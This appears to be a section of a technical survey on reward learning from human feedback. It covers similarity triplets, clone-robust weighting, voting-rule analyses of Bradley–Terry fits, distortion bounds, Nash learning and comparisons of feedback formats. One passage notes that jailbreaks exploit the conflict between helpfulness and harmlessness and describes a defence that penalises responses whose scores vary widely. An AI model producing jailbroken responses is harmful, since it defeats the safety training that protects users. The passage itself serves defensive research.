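Triplets can determine the distances between responses if each response is a point in space and people judge similarity by distance. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) studies when distance comparisons recover the points as the number of points grows. At best, the comparisons determine the points up to a shift, rotation, reflection or change of scale, since none of these changes any answer. If the points lie on a sphere of fixed size, only rotation and reflection remain undetermined, according to *Theoretical Foundations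 of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026).

*Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) gives the number of triplets needed to place n items in d dimensions as around n × d × log n. For 1,000 responses in five dimensions, that is about 35,000 of the 166 million possible triplets. With far fewer, very different arrangements of the points fit the same triplet answers.

Even the answers to every possible triplet may not show how similar the responses are if they form well-separated clusters. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives the example of a list of words that is half colours and half animals. Suppose three responses are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and three more are at 100, 101 and 103. Moving the second group to 100, 110 and 130 makes it ten times as spread out but doesn't change the answer to any triplet. Triplets therefore can't show whether the second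 group contains near-duplicates or quite different responses. Asking which of two pairs is more alike, where the pairs have no response in common, would distinguish these cases.

None of these questions reveals which responses are better. Rewards of 2, 1, −1 and 1 for A, B, C and D fit a grouping that puts only B and D together. Rewards of −2, −1, 1 and −1 fit it equally well, although they rank C, the answer that produces chlorine gas, highest. The gap between any two responses is also the same size under both sets of rewards, so triplets about these gaps can't distinguish the two sets either.

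Preferences are still needed to show which groups are better, but good groups reduce how many are needed. If 20 responses fall into four groups and all the responses within a group are equally good, five error-free comparisons are enough to rank the groups. Ranking 20 unrelated responses takes at least 62 comparisons in the worst case.

### Learning features before preferences

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, use similarity questions to teach a robot what matters to people before asking what they prefer. SIRL stands for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning. It works in two stages:

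1. People see three trajectories and pick the two most alike. A neural network learns to describe each trajectory with a short list of numbers, its features, so that similar trajectories have similar features.
2. People compare pairs of trajectories by preference. A second network learns a Bradley–Terry reward from the features, which stay fixed.

If someone picks trajectories 1 and 2 from a set of three, the loss for the first stage is

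max(d(1,2) − d(1,3) + α, 0) + max(d(1,2) − d(2,3) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two trajectories' features. The loss is zero once the third trajectory is farther from each of the others than they are from each other, by a margin of at least α.

Similarity answers can reveal features that preferences miss. If someone wants a robot arm to stay high above a table and doesn't care about the laptop on it, their preferences give no information about the laptop. A network trained on those preferences may discard the laptop's position, which the next user might care about.

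Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people in a small grid world and on a simulated robot arm, with four features determining every reward in each. They compared SIRL with networks trained on the same number of preference questions, answered by 1, 10 or 50 simulated people. They also compared it with a network trained to compress and reconstruct trajectories, and with an untrained network with random features. With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL predicted both the true features and new preferences better than every baseline. With only 100, it predicted preferences on the arm no better than chance, and training it on unlabelled trajectories first only brought it level with the reconstruction network. The random features were often better than features learned from preferences, which suggests that learning the wrong features can be worse than learning none.

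In a study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the arm. SIRL's features were twice as predictive of the true features as random ones were, and they led to more accurate rewards (p = 0.025). They also helped in learning the preferences of a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out (p = 0.043).

The study is weaker evidence than the simulation that asking about similarity helps. SIRL had 1,000 similarity answers that the untrained network did not, and the researchers didn't test whether 1,000 extra preferences would have helped as much. They also told participants which two features mattered, the distances to the table and the laptop. Even so, some participants struggled to judge similarity when both features changed, because they had to decide which counted more. Their answers may therefore have depended partly on their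 preferences.

Later work uses triplets to record either similarity or preference. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines how well a robot's features match a person's by whether the same videos are more alike under both. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) uses triplets ranked from best to worst, so they carry preferences. Anyone reusing a dataset of triplets needs to know which question people answered.

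### Learning what counts as varied

In *Diversity from Human Feedback*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use triplets to learn a measure of variety. In their method, DivHF, a person picks which two of three behaviours are most alike and which two are most different. DivHF then applies a formula like Bradley–Terry to pairs of behaviours, with similarity in place of reward. They use the learned measure in MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the space of behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each. A separate score determines which solution is best, because the similarity judgments don't measure quality.

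Despite the method's name, a program, not people, made the similarity judgments in the experiments. It judged 25,000 triplets for each of four simulated robots, based on how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The baselines were an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct trajectories without feedback, and QDHF, a similar method with a different loss.

In the table, accuracy is the share of new triplets for which a method identified both the most similar and the most different pair. Guessing would give 17 percent. The score is the total quality of the solutions across cells defined by the true measure, as a percentage of the total MAP-Elites achieved using that measure directly.

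| Robot | Accuracy: autoencoder | Accuracy: QDHF | Accuracy: DivHF | Score: autoencoder | Score: QDHF | Score: DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17% | 36% | 56% | 29% | 31% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 56% | 66% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 37% | 61% | 72% | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% | 31% | 40% | 29% | 48% |

Feedback clearly helped, but even with error-free answers DivHF reached at most half the score of the true measure. Accuracy on triplets did not reliably predict the final result. For HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF was only 35 percent accurate but scored 54 percent, compared with 33 percent for the full version.

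When Wang and colleagues plotted the learned space, it looked like a rotated copy of the true one. The theory predicts this, because similarity answers can't determine a rotation.

### When people sort by different features

People often disagree about what makes two things alike. Jain, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *It's just a matter of perspective(s)*, asked 20 crowd workers to sort 25 images of shapes that varied in colour and size. Most workers (85 percent) sorted by shape, while 10 percent sorted by colour and 5 percent by size. Those who sorted by shape also disagreed about how finely to divide the shapes. Some put all the polygons together, while others separated rectangles from triangles.

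As with preferences, a split vote on one pair doesn't show why people disagree. People might vote "same" half the time for a red square and a red circle because half of them sort by colour and half by shape, or because everyone considers both and is unsure.

Whole sorts contain more information. If two people use the same hierarchy of categories at different levels of detail, any two of their groups either don't overlap or fit one inside the other. Groups that partly overlap suggest that people are using different features. Here are three ways to sort the answers about bathroom mould, assuming that C is as short as B and D:

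| Sorted by | Groups |
|---|---|
| Safety | {A, B, D} and {C} |
| Length | {A} and {B, C, D} |
| Advice given | {A}, {B, D} and {C} |

The safety and length sorts conflict, because {A, B, D} and {B, C, D} share two responses but each contains one that the other doesn't. The third sort is compatible with both, so we can learn little from very small groups about which feature someone used. Jain and colleagues recover the most popular hierarchy by looking for the largest collection of compatible sorts. One odd placement isn't enough to show that someone used a different feature, since *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* found that people put some confusing items in different groups even when they agree on the feature and the level of detail.

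Triplets can show disagreement too, but only if several people answer each one. *Cat, Rat, Meow* used at least 17 judgments for each of 2,555 triplets about words, then kept only the majority answer and discarded 16 tied triplets. Using the majority answer is reasonable for measuring how well a model matches typical human judgments. For training a reward, the vote counts and annotator identifiers are worth keeping, since someone who groups by length in one triplet will tend to do so in others.

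Grouping by surface style is dangerous if engineers then freeze the features, as SIRL does. If everyone sorts by length, the network may give B and C identical features. Any reward based on those features must then score the harmless answer and the poisonous one equally, however many preferences people provide later. Engineers can check for this by asking people to compare responses with identical features. A consistent preference shows that the features are missing something.

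Clear instructions help. The workers sorting clothes had to ignore small details and judge the overall style. For safety advice, it makes more sense to tell people to ignore style and ask whether a reader would act the same way after either response.

### How near-duplicates change a fitted reward

Groupings also matter when engineers learn a reward only from preferences, because near-duplicates can change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B. Now add B′, a near-duplicate of B that everyone ranks just below B.

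| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

When people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by their average win rate. B therefore gets the highest reward, 0.31 above A's. The fitted model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but 60 percent actually prefer A.

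The duplicate helps its own side here, whereas in choices from a set, duplicates split their side's vote. In pairwise data generally, duplicates help whichever response usually beats them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs a population that prefers X to Y 64 percent of the time, Y to Z 64 percent, and Z to X 55 percent. X has the highest average win rate, at 54.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for Y. Adding an exact copy of Z raises Y to 54.7 percent and lowers X to 51.3 percent, because Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to it. Y now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preferences have changed.

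Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if a sufficiently similar new response has almost no effect. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

- The new response and its near-duplicate get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

The definition assumes enough data to show the true win rate for every pair. The example with X, Y and Z proves that the standard fit isn't robust even to exact copies. Engineers can merge exact copies before training, but there is no natural similarity cut-off for merging near-duplicates.

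### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give each response a weight w and minimise

−Σ w(x) × w(y) × P(x over y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(x) × r(x)².

The first sum covers all ordered pairs, and P is the observed win rate. The second term keeps rewards from becoming too large. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The result approximates what the standard method would learn if the data covered that space evenly.

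For example, suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The one at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) reduces this to 0.025 and gives the new response 0.395. Together they have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the first had alone, so the other two responses lose little weight.

According to the theorem, minimising this loss is robust to approximate clones if people choose according to Bradley–Terry and each person's reward changes smoothly from one response to the next. Under these assumptions, people choose between near-duplicates almost at random. The method works on the example with X, Y and Z because Z and its copy share Z's weight, so X still ranks first.

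It doesn't work on the example with A, B and B′. Suppose A has a weight of ½ and the other two have ¼ each. The weighted fit orders responses by weighted average win rate, where a response counts as beating itself half the time:

- A: ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.55
- B: ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.575

B still comes first because everyone prefers B to B′, whereas the theorem requires people to be nearly indifferent between the two. If they were, B's figure would be 0.45 and A would win. In general, B overtakes A in the standard fit if more than 80 percent of people prefer B to B′, and weighting raises this threshold to 90 percent. Real preferences could be stronger than that, for instance if B′ is a copy of B with an obvious spelling mistake.

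Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that near-duplicates can divide their weight very unevenly and that the division can change abruptly. In the square, two identical responses at (1, 1) each get a weight of about 0.19, but moving one of them to (0.998, 1) leaves the other with only 0.0005. Such a split could decide the result for A and B. B's weighted win rate rises to 0.70 if B′ gets nearly all of the half that it shares with B, and falls to 0.45 if B gets nearly all of it.

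Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose that similar items should have similar weights, and that adding a near-duplicate should affect only the weights of items near it. They prove that no method can meet both requirements, give items in symmetrical positions equal weights, and keep the total weight of every cluster steady. Their method therefore lets some weight move between neighbouring items.

A simpler solution to the example is to give each group of near-duplicates the same total weight and leave out comparisons within groups. A's reward is then higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The engineer can still fit the comparisons between B and B′ separately to order responses within the group. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping responses for another reason. In most datasets, each response appears in only one comparison, but a group appears in many, so its win rates can be measured.

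### Testing the weights and choosing a distance

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played three types of annotator with different interests. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which nearly duplicate those about food. Each dataset contained 1,000 comparisons.

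With the standard method, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. Two of the three types, 70 percent of the population, preferred art to food, so the extra restaurant descriptions gave art more comparisons it was likely to win. With the weighted method, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers had designed this population to show the problem, so the experiment doesn't measure how often near-duplicates change a reward in practice.

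The weights depend on how engineers measure distance. Halpern and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees robustness only for the chosen distance and space of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, distances came from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each text. Embeddings may place "mix bleach with vinegar" close to "never mix bleach with vinegar" because both are about the same topic. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that embedding similarity gave worse results than three text-matching measures when removing redundant lines of reasoning, probably because embedding models learn to detect differences in topic rather than logic. But text matching can treat reworded versions of the same response as different, as it would with B and D.

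An engineer can use triplets to choose between distance measures. *Cat, Rat, Meow* measures the share of triplets in which a model's choice matches the majority of people, and the same test works for responses. The triplets should include difficult cases, such as a safe answer, a reworded copy of it, and a copy that reverses its warning. If a distance measure places the reversed copy closer to the original than the reworded one, the weighted loss will treat a safe answer and a dangerous one as near-duplicates.

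## Combining answers from people who disagree

Fitting one reward to the answers of people who disagree is a way of counting votes. The loss function determines the voting rule, and the format of the questions limits which rules are available. As in some elections, adding a near-duplicate of a response can change which response gets the highest reward, even if nobody's preferences change.

### A Bradley–Terry fit is a Borda count

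*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Average | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% | 1 |
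| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% | 2 |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% | 0 |

Most people like blue best, but red has the highest average win rate (Borda score). A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives red the highest reward. It predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 percent do.

The proof that this always happens is short. Suppose people compare all pairs equally often and each response can have any reward. Write P(A over y) for the share of people who prefer A to y, and count A as beating itself half the time. The fit minimises

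−Σ P(x over y) × log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

summed over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in r(A) makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ σ(r(A) − r(y)) = Σ P(A over y),

where both sums run over every response y. The right-hand side is A's Borda score times the number of responses. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(A), and the function is the same for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher reward.

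Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo's work in the 1920s. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version for RLHF with a penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite when people are unanimous.

Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters rather than setting each response's score freely. As a result, they can violate a basic requirement of voting rules, that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one should rank higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when the reward is restricted to a linear function of fixed features. The parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one.

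Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls from seven wins to five. Blue still has six, so it now comes first.

### Taking the majority answer first

Developers often collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority answer. Every P in the proof is then 0 or 1, so a response's total is the number of rivals it beats by majority vote. Ordering responses by this number is the Copeland rule, which puts blue first in the example.

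Blue is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. The Copeland rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, whereas the Borda count may not. But the Copeland rule counts a 51 percent majority as much as a 99 percent one. The sizes of the fitted rewards also lose their meaning. If the majority answers form a consistent ranking, the fit keeps pushing the rewards apart until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

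In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that standard training often follows the Copeland rule. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, all the observed win rates are 0 or 1 without any majority vote. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks the Condorcet winner first, and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. They call this match with the Copeland rule "largely incidental", since developers use one label per pair to save money.

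This defence is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the winner among the recorded labels, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose we separately draw one of the five people at random to label each pair of colours. Blue wins both its comparisons in only 36 percent of datasets, red wins both its comparisons in 40 percent, and the labels form a cycle in the rest. With 25 labels per pair and a majority vote, blue wins both 72 percent of the time. If one annotator ranks all the responses, as in InstructGPT's data, the fit puts that annotator's favourite first. And a neural network that learns from thousands of similar prompts probably averages their labels to some extent, which moves its ranking back towards the Borda count.

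### What a voting rule needs to know

In 1977 Peter Fishburn divided voting rules that choose Condorcet winners into classes based on the information each rule needs. Researchers now use the same classes for other rules, including the Borda count.

| Class | Information needed | Examples | Data that provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Which response wins each pair | Copeland | The majority answer for every pair |
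| C2 | How many people prefer each response in each pair | Borda, ranked pairs, maximal lotteries | All the votes on every pair |
| C3 | More than the pairwise counts | Random dictatorship | Rankings, or choices from the full set |

Ranked pairs uses the sizes of the majorities, which C1 rules ignore. As *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains, ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle. In the earlier cycle, X beats Y and Y beats Z with 64 percent of the vote each, and Z beats X with 55 percent. Ranked pairs accepts the first two majorities and rejects the third, so X comes first. The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie because each response wins once. An engineer who has stored only the majority winner of each pair can't use ranked pairs later.

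A "neither" button adds a choice about how to measure the strength of a victory. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, A's margin is 20 votes. The margin is also 20 if 20 people prefer A and 80 answer "neither". Some C2 rules treat these results alike, while others count only the votes for the winner and so rank the first as the stronger victory. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) shows that the distinction disappears when everyone gives a complete ranking without ties.

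Random dictatorship picks a person at random and uses their first choice, so a response liked best by 30 percent of people appears 30 percent of the time. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) notes that it belongs to neither C1 nor C2, because it needs to know each person's first choice. Two populations show why pairwise votes aren't enough:

| Population | A against B | A against C | B against C | First choices |
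|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank ABC, half CBA | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank BAC, half CAB | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | B 50%, C 50% |

A system that follows people's first choices should never produce B for the first population or A for the second. No method that uses only pairwise counts can follow this rule, because it would have to treat both populations the same way.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with the range of first-choice shares that fit the pairwise votes. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so its share can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the table, this allows each response any share up to 50 percent. In the colour example, the limits are 40 percent for red, 60 percent for blue and zero for green. These limits add up to 100 percent, as the shares must, so the votes determine the shares exactly.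 This reasoning assumes that everyone has a consistent ranking and reports it without error.

### Votes and strength of feeling

Even complete rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60 percent of people value response A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins the vote 60–40. But B's average reward is 0.94, compared with 0.6 for A.

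Mistakes in people's choices can correct this result. Suppose people choose A with probability σ(β × reward gap), where β measures how reliably they choose the response they value more. At β = 10, people in the majority choose A only 73 percent of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while the minority almost always chooses B, so B wins the vote 56–44. A wins only if β is above about 16.

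In general, however, votes don't reliably show which response has the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The others badly need to know about the grant. The table adds illustrative numbers, with β = 1.

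| Population | Vote for leaving it out | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers leaving it out by 0.41 | 60% | 0.41 in favour of leaving it out |
| 80% prefer leaving it out by 1.1, 20% prefer including it by 6 | 60% | 0.32 in favour of including it |

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with at least two responses and two types of people, no method can learn the order of average rewards from any number of anonymous comparisons. The result holds for any continuous formula that relates reward gaps to choices.

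Comparisons never reveal the level of a person's rewards, so a sensible goal shouldn't depend on it. The average is a natural target because adding 10 to all of one group's rewards doesn't change which response has the highest average, though it can change which response is best for the worst-off group. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem.

A Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have an average reward of 1.00, compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but they have the highest Borda score because they beat each alternative with 50.3 percent of the vote.

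The fitted reward also depends on which responses people compare. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with three responses in which raising the third one's share of the dataset from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two gets the higher reward. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions and the top option for 9 percent. These figures show the possible effect of an uneven dataset but don't measure how uneven real datasets are.

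### How much average reward a vote can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use a ratio called distortion to measure how much average reward a method can lose when people disagree. Distortion is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward the method's policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method could lose half the achievable average reward. They assume that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β.

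If each person answers only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

| β | Chooses the better response when the gap is 0.1 | When the gap is 1 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 62% | 99% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |

The limit arises because voting gives weak preferences more weight per unit of reward than strong ones. At β = 10, ten people who each prefer A by 0.1 give A an expected lead of 4.6 votes. One person who prefers B by 1 gives B a lead of 1 vote, although the total reward at stake is the same. Preferences weaker than 0.1 can increase this imbalance to a factor of 5, the distortion in the table.

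Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most a constant multiple of β². These bounds apply when training doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. When it does, as is usually the case, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other.

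These are worst cases, and the populations that produce them may be unusual. In the example with A and B, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.94 / 0.6, or about 1.6.

### Getting more information from each person

Someone who answers the same question many times reveals how strongly they feel, at least under the Bradley–Terry model. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many answers this takes. If a person prefers A with probability p, their reward gap times β is log(p / (1 − p)), which equals

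[p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

The chance that someone chooses A every time in k answers is p to the power k, so k answers are enough to estimate the kth term without bias. A single answer gives only the first term, which is the ordinary vote margin. With d answers, of which W favour A, the estimate is

[H(W) − H(d − W)] / β, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0.

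On average, this equals the first d terms divided by β. The error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward that the engineer wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious approach, fitting each person's reward gap within its allowed range and averaging the results, needs more answers, and their number grows with 1/Δ².

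The number of answers needed from each person can still be large when some people feel strongly. In the Pell Grant example, the average of this estimate favours the wrong answer until each person has answered 52 times. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that collects a random number of answers from each person and gives extra weight to the rare long series of answers. On average it needs only a constant number of answers per person, though a few people still have to answer many times. Even a few repeats would be a change for LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

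Another approach is to collect an answer from every type of person on each pair and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that minimising a suitably scaled loss on these pairs gives the policy with the best average reward, adjusted for the usual penalty on drift. This works because, under Bradley–Terry, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are exp(sum of their reward gaps). In the Pell Grant example, a representative group has four people who want to leave the information out and one who wants it included. When all five agree, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of including it, which is correct. But they agree on only about one pair in 210, so each usable pair would require over 1,000 answers.

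In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of people, training only on unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. However, the researchers redrew the simulated answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test didn't measure the effect of discarding data. They also prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward for each type and then averaging the rewards makes use of those pairs.

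Another method from Shirali and colleagues needs only two comparisons from each person. It uses them to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then adjusts the fit for this variance. This worked in a small simulation with three equally common types of people, but it can fail when a small group feels very strongly. In the Pell Grant population, the true average favours including the information by 0.32, but the estimate favours leaving it out by 0.41 before the adjustment and by 0.70 after it.

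All these methods treat consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences. A careful annotator with mild preferences may answer as consistently as a careless one with strong preferences, and would then get too much influence over the average. Aiyer and Shao avoid this problem by assuming that β is known and the same for everyone. They also assume that people don't repeat earlier answers from memory.

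### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

An engineer can also use the votes directly, without recovering the average reward or any other single reward. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability of being produced, such that no other set of probabilities would win more than half the votes against it. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets a probability of 1. If there is a cycle, the lottery mixes the responses in it. In the cycle with X, Y and Z, X and Z each get 42 percent and Y gets 15 percent.

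Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to chatbots. It treats training as a game between two policies, each scored on how often people prefer its responses. The goal is to find a policy that no opponent can beat. In practice, the chatbot usually trains against versions of itself. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) explains that the NLHF game and the maximal lottery game have the same solution because their payoffs differ only in scale and by a constant. For example, winning 60 percent of votes gives a margin of 20 points.

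Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population. In the colour example, RLHF trained the model to answer "red" almost every time, while a method related to NLHF trained it to answer "blue". When the researchers removed green as an option, the RLHF model switched to blue. They also simulated a population of three people whose preferences formed a cycle. The NLHF-style model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the RLHF model always gave the same one. These results closely match the theory, but the task had one prompt and only three possible answers.

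NLHF also has the best possible worst case for average reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower limit for one answer per person, and it stays at about β/2 when training limits how far the policy can move. But NLHF isn't the better choice for every population, since in the example with A and B it chooses A, the response with the lower average reward, if nobody makes mistakes.

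*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises NLHF as pessimistic because it optimizes against the strongest possible opponent. Suppose 51 percent of people rank response W first out of 100 responses, and 49 percent rank it last. Another response, X, beats each of the other 98 with 90 percent of the vote but loses to W by 51 to 49. NLHF always produces W, even though nearly half of people like it least. A Borda count would choose X.

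Kim and colleagues point out that if 50.1 percent of people prefer one of two responses, RLHF and NLHF both produce it every time, unless a penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. A tiny change in opinion can then reverse the system's behaviour. Their method aims to give each response a probability related to the share of people who rank it first.

### Hidden context and separate policies

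Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income or the instructions they received. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how people judge that response.

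Pairwise votes can reveal that people's scores for a response vary widely, because a divisive response wins about half the votes against both good and bad rivals. Suppose scores follow normal distributions, and a response with an average score of 0 is compared with rivals that average 1 and −1. If all the standard deviations are 0.5, the response wins 8 percent of votes against the better rival and 92 percent against the worse one. If its standard deviation is 5 and the rivals' stay at 0.5, it wins 42 and 58 percent.

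The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Without labels showing which goal each annotator had judged, the model still detected that hidden context mattered, and it gave wider ranges of scores where the two goals conflicted. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training) exploit this conflict. Lowering the scores of responses with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses.

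The same adjustment would be harmful in the Pell Grant example. Information about the grant divides users, so it would get a wide range and an even lower score. The ranges also can't show whether users are split into two equal groups with opposite tastes, because the pairwise votes would look the same if everyone were indifferent.

When the system knows something about its users, it can give different groups different answers. If half of users value only response A and half value only B, any policy that treats all users the same has an average reward of 0.5, whereas one that adapts to each group can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to adapt to groups that the engineer names in advance. Groups can overlap, so a user can belong to both "students" and "parents". Each person still answers only one comparison.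 The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

Their guarantee covers every named group at once. The worst-case distortion limit is the same as before, but it improves if members of a group want similar things. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each group, they divided the best average rating that any single policy could achieve by the average rating the group actually got. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary NLHF. The guarantee doesn't cover groups that the engineer didn't name, and the chatbot can only help low-income students in this way if it knows who they are.

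## Choosing and mixing feedback formats

An engineer can ask people to judge the same responses in several formats, and may already have ratings from one project and comparisons from another. Combining these judgments in one reward model makes sense only if people's answers reflect the same preferences in every format.

### People's ratings and comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of chatbot responses. One group of thirteen crowd workers rated the responses individually from 1 to 7, and another group of thirteen compared the two responses in each pair. Equal ratings counted as a tie, and the second group could answer "equal". The researchers pooled three people's answers in each format. They also had GPT-3.5 judge 42,000 pairs both ways.

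| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result, including ties | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tied ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tied comparison, but different ratings | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When people judged the pairs, the formats conflicted on about 59 percent of them, but most of these conflicts involved a tie. A single reward can easily produce such ties, because a reader who slightly prefers one of two good responses may still rate both a 6.

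Opposite winners are harder to explain, but they are still compatible with a single reward and some noise. When both formats produced a winner, the winner from people's ratings differed from the winner from their comparisons 34 percent of the time. If each pooled answer independently matched one true ordering 78 percent of the time, the two formats would disagree 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or about 34 percent, of the time.

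The study does not report how often two groups disagree when they use the same format, so it cannot show how much of the conflict comes from the format. The closest figure is for comparisons, where one person agreed with the pooled answer of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one side chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1 percent of the time. Here both sides pooled three people's answers, which should have raised agreement further, so the format probably had some effect, but much less than the 59 percent suggests.

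For GPT-3.5, differences between annotators can't explain the conflicts, because the same model gave both sets of answers with its randomness turned off. But the model may have been sensitive to any change in the prompt, not just a change of format.

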